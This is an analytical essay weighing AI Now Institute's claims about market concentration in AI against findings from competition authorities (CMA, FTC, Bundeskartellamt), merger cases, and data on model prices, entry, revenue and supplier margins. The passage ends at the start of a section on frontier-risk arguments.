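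For its 2024 update, the CMA took its count of foundation models from Stanford University and much of its information about deals from company announcements and the press. SOMO and Common Wealth used many of the same kinds of public sources, so it isn't surprising that all three noticed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Their agreement is evidence that the deals exist, which nobody disputes, but it is little help in judging the deals' effects.

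The CMA, the European Commission, the FTC and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on competition in AI in July 2024, so similar warnings after that date may partly reflect coordination. The FTC also had personal connections to Whittaker, Kak and Myers West, who all advised it while Lina Khan was chair but left before it began its study of partnerships. Campaigners cite the authorities, as the Balanced Economy Project did with the CMA's cloud decision, so the same finding can be counted twice.

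The CMA's findings on cloud profits and Microsoft's licences are the best independent evidence because they draw on information that campaigners could not have obtained. The FTC's independent account of contract terms also draws on such information. Both support AI Now on important points, but neither shows that model developers pay too much for computing power.

The authorities mostly did not examine the companies' political power. The CMA notes that members of Parliament worry about Britain's dependence on a few foreign cloud providers, but says it is "not for the CMA" to set policy on technological sovereignty. Competition authorities do not normally study AI Now's broader complaint that these companies shape laws and public priorities.

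| AI Now's claim | What the authorities found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia dominates AI chips | The CMA called Nvidia the lead supplier in 2024 but saw signs of diversification. The French authority warned of dependence on CUDA. Neither study measured Nvidia's profits or the cost of leaving. | Nvidia's lead corroborated, its market power not examined |
| A few companies dominate the cloud | The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power. The European Commission designated both as gatekeepers. Google is much smaller, and neither authority made a separate finding on the market for AI computing. | Corroborated for general cloud services, qualified for AI |
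| High costs keep competitors out | The CMA found substantial barriers to entry in cloud infrastructure. The French authority found high barriers for model developers, while the Japanese one drew attention to new entrants. | Corroborated for cloud, qualified for models |
| Investments and credits lock developers in | The CMA and the French authority described this as a risk. The CMA later found that credits and ordinary spending agreements were not harming competition in cloud services. | Qualified |
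| The same companies have too much political power | The CMA left questions of technological sovereignty to the government. | Not examined |

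## Merger reviews and antitrust investigations

In a merger review or an antitrust case, a competition authority has to apply a legal test to one deal or one company's conduct, and the company can challenge the result in court. A finding of harm is therefore stronger evidence than a warning in a market study, where the authority can describe any risk it thinks important. A case that closes without such a finding is harder to interpret, because the authority may have closed it before examining competition.

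This happens often under British merger law. The CMA can ask whether a deal harms competition only if the deal meets three conditions:

- One company gains control over another, or more control than it had. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy. Above it are de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and full legal control.
- The target's UK turnover is above a threshold (£70 million until the end of 2024), or the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.
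- The CMA acts within four months of the deal, or of learning the main facts if that is later.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided five cases on AI deals in 2024 and 2025. It closed four because the deal did not meet one of the conditions for a merger review, so it did not rule on whether those deals harmed competition.

### Partnerships outside the CMA's jurisdiction

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was the easiest case. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA found that the deal did not give Microsoft material influence over Mistral. Microsoft's €15 million investment would convert into less than 1 percent of the shares, and Nvidia had invested more. Mistral had committed to buying compute on Azure but got most of its compute elsewhere, and Microsoft could not veto its decisions. The CMA said a compute contract could create material influence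 if it made the developer dependent on the supplier, for example by requiring exclusivity or restricting how the developer sells its technology. This is close to AI Now's idea of dependence, and the CMA could test for it because it had details of the contracts.

The CMA reached the same conclusion about Google's partnership with Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) describes Google as holding non-voting shares, with no seat on the board. Google had a right to be consulted on important business, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters. The CMA had learned of Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while reviewing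 Amazon's deal, although the first version of the agreement dated from October 2022.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA could find no product of which the two companies supplied a quarter. The decision provides evidence that Anthropic was still small in Britain, but very little evidence of anything else.

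Parliament has since widened the test. Under rules in force since January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one company has at least a third of the UK supply of a good or service and UK turnover above £350 million, provided the other has some link to the UK. Amazon's share of UK cloud infrastructure services may be at least a third, so a similar deal today might well qualify for review.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

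The CMA looked into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because of Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the authority had not looked into the deal in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. The four-month limit for reviewing Microsoft's acquisition of material influence had since passed, so the CMA could consider only whether Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

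The CMA answered no, but much of what it found supports AI Now. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute, which let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's actions, the details of which are redacted, had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position as a supplier of critical inputs.

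Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI chose which models to build, made a deal with Apple and raised money from new investors. From January 2025 it could also get more of its compute from other providers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

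The CMA also described Microsoft as an influential actor in the events around Altman's return to OpenAI, rather than a driver of them. That seems more accurate than the 2023 op-ed's claim that his return showed Big Tech in charge, and the CMA had read the internal documents. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Microsoft then offered jobs to him and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without this support. But most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign, and Microsoft had only an indirect say in the new board, through Altman.

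The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* dates the formal launch to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics of the timing suspected the government had pressed regulators to put economic growth first. Ministers had replaced the CMA's chair that January. The one-day inquiry was a formality, since the CMA had been gathering evidence for over a year. But the delay may have affected the outcome, because the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that reduced OpenAI's need for Microsoft's compute, including some announced only six weeks earlier.

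Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had faced the same problem in 2023. It too thought Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest, according to its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. German merger law requires the target to have substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had no such activities until 2023. The authority did not think Microsoft's influence had deepened by then in a way that would count as a new merger. It said it would look again if that influence grew, and that ordinary competition law still applied to the two companies' cooperation.

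In both countries, the investor gained its influence when the developer was too small or too new to attract a review, well before the developer became important.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by hiring the founders and engineers and paying for a licence to the technology. The start-up continues to exist, with its name and some of its business. US law requires companies to notify the authorities of large acquisitions and wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. Hiring people does not trigger this duty. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the start-up can still use its technology and license it to others. US authorities can challenge such a deal later, but by then the engineers have moved and the old company is hard to rebuild.

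In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats the deal as a merger because the team's know-how was the core of the business and let the team continue the same work at Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team might count as a merger even without a licence. To meet the 25 percent share-of-supply test, it counted visits to chatbot websites and included ChatGPT's with Microsoft's.

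Inflection is the only one of the five cases in which the CMA went on to examine competition. It found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and had failed to grow its user base. Pi was about as capable as many rivals and had a reputation for emotional intelligence, but competitors didn't see that as a threat and thought they could copy its features. Potential business customers saw no particular advantage in Inflection's models. The CMA therefore found no "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition. The CMA needs only a realistic prospect at this first stage to begin an in-depth investigation, so the clearance is fairly strong evidence that this deal did little harm.

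| Deal | Date of CMA decision | Did the larger company gain the required control? | Reason for closing the case | Competition assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | No realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition | Yes |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Turnover and share of supply too low | No |
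| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Influence since 2019, no later rise to control | No new merger to review | No |

Other European authorities agreed that the Inflection deal was a merger but couldn't review it. Webjosh's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* reports that the European Commission called it a concentration, the EU's legal term for a merger. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals. *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), from the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, describes the deal as a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, enough to meet the value threshold in German law. The authority still couldn't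 review the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users.

The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, wants to lower that threshold to €300 million and to count a target's potential or future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. Counting future business would directly address the problem with young AI companies, but it would make it harder for companies to predict whether they had to notify a deal.

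Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 was much larger. Groq designed chips for inference, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, had earlier worked on Google's first TPU. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Ross and other senior staff, while Groq continued as a separate company with its own cloud service. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion. Investors had valued the whole of Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, so Nvidia apparently thought the engineers were worth a great deal to itself or to a competitor.

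Groq is a harder case than Inflection because it sold an alternative to Nvidia's main product, though its sales were tiny compared with Nvidia's. US justice officials are asking whether Nvidia's hiring of Groq staff was a disguised acquisition, according to LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026). If they decide it was, they would still have to show that Groq could have become a serious rival.

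### Open investigations of Nvidia and Microsoft

The French case against Nvidia began with a raid in September 2023. The Autorité de la concurrence's *An unannounced inspection was carried out in the graphics cards sector* names no company and says only that investigators suspected anticompetitive practices. The authority added that a raid does not presuppose a breach of the law. In July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the head of its investigation service, said "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). His remark does not indicate the outcome, because in the French system the service that investigates does not make the final decision.

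The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years. It is also reviewing how Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to share open-weight models, could affect competition (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). One possible concern is that Nvidia could make the models there easier to run on its own chips than on competitors'. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds that buy its chips could also expose it to a lawsuit. These press accounts of confidential inquiries indicate what officials are examining, but any accusations and supporting evidence would become public only if officials filed a complaint.

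In 2020, China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on conditions that included continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. It opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's antimonopoly law. It said it would investigate further.

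The Chinese regulator's announcement is the closest any of the three countries has come to a public finding against Nvidia, but it is weak evidence of market power. The regulator made it during trade talks with the United States and published no detailed reasoning. US export controls had also stopped Nvidia from selling many of its best chips in China, regardless of what it had promised. Rahmoune (2026), in *Nvidia a promis à la Chine de garder une technologie clé*, describes another reported promise, to keep a strategic technology out of the United States. If the report is correct, China used the merger review partly for industrial policy.

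Microsoft faces a broad FTC investigation, first reported in the press in November 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC had sent Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about software licences and the way Microsoft combines AI with its other products. The CMA is pursuing similar concerns over business software. In Germany, Microsoft has been under special abuse control since September 2024. For five years, this allows the Bundeskartellamt to stop anticompetitive practices anywhere in Microsoft's business, even when no merger is involved (Bundeskartellamt, 2024).

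### Generative AI in the Google search case

In an antitrust case about search engines, a US court considered whether AI developers threaten Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and let Google keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

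Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". It had hardly come up at the trial in 2023, but by the hearings on remedies in 2025 many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. Investors had also given the chatbots' developers far more money than any new search engine could expect to raise. Mehta thought these companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. This made him cautious about drastic remedies. But he also worried that Google would repeat its old tactics, so he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app.

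AI Now disputes the premise that AI start-ups are independent challengers. *Artificial Power*, which it published three months before the ruling, argued that the large companies gain whichever start-up succeeds, because they supply all of them. If so, a court that relies on those start-ups to restrain Google is relying partly on Google's customers, such as Anthropic. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies but dropped the demand in March 2025.

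The objection has merit, but it doesn't refute Mehta. A developer can rent Google's chips and still take users away from its search engine. Google may accept that loss because refusing to rent the chips would mean losing the cloud business too. ChatGPT, the chatbot most likely to draw people away from Google, came from a company in which Google had no stake. AI Now's argument is stronger about the longer term, because a supplier that feels seriously threatened can raise its prices or offer less capacity when a contract ends. Mehta's remedies cover search data and distribution but not computing power, which was not at issue in the case.

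### Why the authorities have blocked none of these deals

The outcomes have different causes. The facts were reassuring in the Mistral and Inflection cases, because Microsoft had bought very little influence over Mistral and Inflection was losing to its competitors. Legal limits explain much more of the OpenAI outcome. The British and German authorities both thought Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI, but neither could review how it had gained that influence. The Amazon decision is not evidence either way.

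The CMA's Google–Anthropic decision was reassuring in 2024 but is now out of date. The CMA cleared the partnership "in its current form", when Anthropic's UK turnover was under £70 million. Google's investment and Anthropic's spending commitments have both grown greatly since then. Anthropic also now has more suppliers, so the CMA might reach the same decision, but it would have to review new contracts.

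Authorities can stop a deal in this industry when it is a conventional acquisition. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Arm was an established company, Nvidia wanted all of it, and the FTC could act before the deal closed. The AI partnerships had none of these features, so the lack of prohibitions is weak evidence that they are harmless. AI Now also can't fairly cite it as proof that regulators have failed, because in the one case where the CMA examined competition, it found nothing to prohibit.

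## Prices, entry and revenue among model developers

If a few chip and cloud companies controlled AI, the market for models should have few new developers, the same leaders year after year, and prices that stay high. Many new developers, changing leaders and falling prices would count against the idea that suppliers decide who may compete. They would not show that suppliers are weak, because a supplier can keep most of the profit even when its customers compete fiercely.

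### The price of a fixed capability

Developers charge by the token, but token prices alone are misleading because a newer model may give a better answer or use many more tokens to produce it. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone then charged for that model. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They estimated that from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score on graduate-level science questions or competition mathematics fell by a factor of five to ten per year. The result for software engineering was similar but rested on only 21 prices.

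*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses data up to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Holding capability, speed and a few other features constant, it finds that token prices fell 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger decline, five- to tenfold, when they counted only the best-value models, but the decline was only about half as large when they included every model.

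Older estimates vary much more. In 2025 Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

| What the researchers held constant | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a science or mathematics benchmark | Five- to tenfold fall | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Capability, speed and other features | 71 percent fall | Zhang and colleagues |
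| The model itself, weighted by use | About 11 percent rise | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nothing (average price paid per token) | 17 percent fall | Zhang and colleagues |

Developers seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. Prices fall because a developer releases a new model that does more for the same money, and buyers move to it. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive once their introductory prices ended.

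A capability becomes cheap soon after it stops being the best available, so customers who always want the best model have benefited much less from falling prices. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. Frontier models also use more tokens per task, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

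### How suppliers profit while prices fall

The price of an answer has three parts:

Price of an answer = operations needed × price per operation × developer's markup

The first two can fall a lot without anyone giving up profit. Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better algorithms by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so none can charge much more than its costs. After removing the effect of hardware improvements, they found that the computing needed for an answer falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, based on the prices buyers paid. Together, these trends make an answer about 4.5 times cheaper each year, with Nvidia's profit still included in the chip prices.

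Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, compared with 73.4 percent a year earlier. At a gross margin of 50 percent, its products would have cost about half as much. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, ordinary progress also halves the price of a given capability in under seven months. A supplier's margin affects how high prices are but barely affects how fast they fall, so the price declines are poor evidence against Nvidia's market power.

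Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 67%. In roughly the same quarter, Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion, and Landymore's (2026) *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Nvidia's operating profit was nearly three times the two developers' combined revenue.

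This comparison somewhat exaggerates the suppliers' advantage. Nvidia also sells chips for advertising systems and many other uses, and developers choose to spend on future models well before those models earn anything. The shortage of computing power has also continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. It is not yet clear whether Nvidia can keep its margin once the shortage ends.

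### New developers and changing leaders

Many companies have entered the market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of model developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and the number of companies that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90. But most of the new developers released open-weight models, and the number of closed-model developers hardly changed. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or Amazon, but they took most of their data from public web pages, so others can check the counts.

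The leading models also changed quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

Zhang and colleagues followed individual models for longer. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. This is partly because developers replace their own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share in the four weeks after Anthropic released its successor. But across all frontier models, competitors' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, or about two thirds under a different definition of the frontier. A developer's lead in capability shrinks more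 slowly, halving in roughly 12 to 17 months.

OpenRouter data overstate how readily customers switch models, because a customer there can switch by changing one line of code. The data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and large negotiated contracts. Even on OpenRouter, buyers switch much faster for programming than for role-play, and frontier models used for translation don't lose share at all. Demirer and colleagues also found that about half of the companies buying through Microsoft's Azure used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those still gave over 90 percent of their work to a single model.

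Du calculates that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is still above the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, but the market is now far less concentrated than the one for AI chips.

Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. But the two companies count revenue differently. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic is understood to include the cloud company's cut in some marketplace sales, while OpenAI leaves it out of certain sales. The hyperscalers' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or about $5.6 billion of the second-quarter figure if that share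 was steady. The cloud companies would have had to keep 88 percent of that $5.6 billion to account for Anthropic's lead, which is hardly plausible.

The AI Now Institute can still point out that the lead passes among only a few companies. In June 2025 it named the key players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said this list had barely changed in two years. All three companies that led OpenRouter in 2025 are on it, as are both contenders for the most revenue in 2026. Dozens of companies have entered the market, but mostly behind these six.

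### Whose money and computing the entrants use

Eight well-known developers started outside large technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have taken money from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those three developers and xAI have rented computing power from at least one of these cloud providers.

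Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have all taken investment from Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business. DeepSeek is the exception among the eight companies, having trained its V3 model on its own chips with money from the hedge fund that created it. The other seven have all had capital or computing from a large cloud company. Mistral and xAI had fairly loose ties, since Microsoft's stake in Mistral was tiny and xAI owned most of the computing it used. The eight are also a poor sample of the 85 companies on OpenRouter, because they are all prominent.

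The 2023 op-ed's slogan that there is no AI without Big Tech roughly fits this count if Big Tech includes Alibaba. Its narrower claim, that companies have little alternative to Microsoft, Google or Amazon, fits only the American developers and, to a lesser extent, Mistral.

Nvidia's sales suggest that computing power is spreading beyond the hyperscalers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter, or 56 percent of its data-centre sales. The reported growth rates imply that their share was about 69 percent a year earlier. Some of the other buyers are neoclouds that rent their chips to hyperscalers, so control of computing power has probably shifted less than the sales figures suggest.

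### Open-weight models and dependence on compute

Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argue in a 2024 Nature paper, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, that openness alone leaves the concentration of power in place. They were responding to the objection that open-weight models contradict AI Now's argument, since anyone can download one and run it without the developer's permission. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a model. But users still need computing power, and anyone building a new model also needs data, labour and software frameworks that large companies mostly developed. Those companies can also profit from other people's improvements and rent out the machines that run the models.

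Their argument is weaker for running models than for training them. More than 20 companies host some of the open-weight models that Demirer and colleagues studied, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. Cerebras and Groq have hosted models on chips they designed themselves rather than on Nvidia's. These models still need compute, but no single cloud company can cut off their users. However, Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face suggest that this independence can be fragile.

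Training is a harder test of whether a developer can do without Nvidia or an American cloud. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, so it is possible. But Huawei also designs chips and runs a cloud, much as Google does, so its example doesn't show that a small company could do the same. The Financial Times reported the same year that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after technical problems.

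Open-weight models also receive only a small share of spending. They cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar capability, yet Demirer and colleagues found that they consistently supplied less than 30 percent of tokens. At 30 percent of tokens and a tenth of the price, they would receive about 4 percent of spending. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, attributes this pattern to customers using open models for cheap, high-volume tasks and closed models where mistakes have serious consequences. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much as one small open model from Alibaba's Qwen series, yet it was used far more.

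Open models' low revenue understates their effect on prices, because closed developers have to consider them when setting prices even if their customers stay. But closed developers evidently still have some pricing power.

### Four accounts of where the market is heading

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. The reason is a high fixed cost and a low cost of serving each extra customer:

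Average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity + cost of serving one more unit

Suppose research and training cost $10 billion a year, and serving a million tokens costs $1. A developer that sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year has an average cost of $2 per million. A competitor with the same research and training costs but a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11 per million. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and that is broadly what followed.

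In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading developers as fierce, but warn that the market could tip towards one company. Like the CMA, they worry about vertical integration, since a cloud company with its own models could charge rival developers more for computing or give them less of it.

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj examine whether a developer can keep its discoveries to itself, and who controls the other things a successful model needs, such as computing power and access to customers. Economists call these complementary assets. If ideas leak quickly but a few companies control the complementary assets, newcomers can build good models and still end up in subordinate roles. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected a concentrated market. They thought the best hope for open models might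 be a "rogue" technology giant that released them to hurt its competitors, which reasonably describes Meta's strategy with Llama at the time.

The optimistic view draws on the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed in the early 1980s. Even a monopolist has to keep prices near cost if a competitor can enter, undercut it and leave again without losing its investment. Model development doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can recover the cost of a failed training run. But frontier models lose their value so fast that past spending gives an incumbent little protection, so the market is more open than one would expect from its costs.

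The fast turnover of models also favours companies that can pay for large amounts of computing every year, and the companies that sell it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of each year's investment in new model versions only replaces what competitors have made obsolete. Buyers also care much more about capability than price, so a developer can't easily stop investing and compete on price instead.

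| Account | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | The leader's advantage lasts longer with each generation, and rivals leave the frontier | Models lead for only a few months, but few new developers reach the frontier |
| Vertical integration | Cloud companies restrict rivals' computing while their own models gain customers | Google sells computing to Anthropic, whose revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's |
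| Complementary assets | Many developers compete, while their suppliers keep most of the profit | Nvidia earns far more than the two largest independent developers, which made losses |
| Contestable markets | Entry reduces profits at every stage, including chips | Entry has lowered the price of a given capability, but Nvidia's gross margin has held steady |

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's account currently fits the evidence best. It is also consistent with most of what AI Now says about suppliers, except the idea that suppliers decide which developer wins. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, likewise argues that the structure of the chain determines where market power can lie. A few years of plentiful chips would test these accounts better. If Nvidia's margin fell and the developers' margins rose, scarcity would have explained much of the current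 difference in margins.

### Revenue and the 2025 forecast

In June 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote of AI companies, "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses and predicted that the bubble would burst. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), part of the same report, described AI as an unproven technology with "little market demand".

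The statement about demand was wrong. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. In a podcast interview (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026.

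AI Now's forecast about profit was also poor, at least for Anthropic. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, a year after AI Now saw no prospect of profit. Its third-quarter loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and without those it would have made about $1.4 billion. Still, MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that the second quarter was its only profitable quarter of the last seven. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

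OpenAI remains much closer to AI Now's description. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.51 in the second, although its total loss grew. A particular use of its models can be profitable even while the company loses money on research and free users, but its published results don't report these separately.

AI Now's warning about a bubble is harder to dismiss than its statement about demand. Azhar's figure of $110 billion for a whole year is less than Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to justify the computing it has promised to buy. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between those quarters.

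## Whether concentration counts against concern about frontier risk

Most leading developers do depend on a few companies for chips and computing power, even if the slogans about it go too far. It doesn't follow that governments should worry less about dangerous models. AI Now and its allies connect the two with four arguments, which they often run together:

- Powerful companies gain from talk of catastrophe.
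- Attention is scarce, and the power these companies already have matters more than hypothetical disasters.
- Concentration is itself what makes AI dangerous.
- Rules aimed at frontier models protect the companies that already make them.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest, and each needs different evidence.

### What companies gain from talk of catastrophe

A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. If AI Now is right that companies profit from such warnings, we can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much that should change anyone's mind about the risk.

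Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that frontier models will cause a catastrophe, then hears a developer warn of one. If developers would give this warning 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 40 percent of the time when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.38), or about 9.5 percent. Now suppose the reader learns that warnings are good for business, so developers would give them 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then no longer evidence of danger, and the estimate returns to 5 percent. Lowering it further would require evidence against the danger, which a motive to exaggerate doesn't provide.

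It also isn't clear that the warnings are profitable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had dangerous hacking abilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that announcement began the process that led to an executive order in June, and the government then forced Mythos and a second Anthropic model off the market. Both returned within three weeks, and the publicity may have been worth more than the lost sales, but the announcement was risky as advertising.

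Some people who warn about catastrophe have no product to sell. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If warnings like his were mainly marketing, it would be strange for him to try to draw staff away from the companies. His appeal shows that a person can fear frontier models and distrust the companies that build them for much the same reasons, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

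AI Now's best answer is that a warning can enrich the companies whether or not its author is sincere, since a professor's warning may impress an investor more than a chief executive's would. This may well be true, but it is an argument about how to phrase warnings, or whether to give them in public.

AI Now has a better point about the evidence. Outsiders can't afford to train comparable models, and the companies decide what to disclose about their own, which was Khlaaf's complaint about Mythos. When a few companies control both the models and the information about them, everyone else should be less confident in any estimate of the danger, whether high or low. Giving independent testers more access would help, and people who worry about extinction have also asked for it.

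### Scarce attention and present harms

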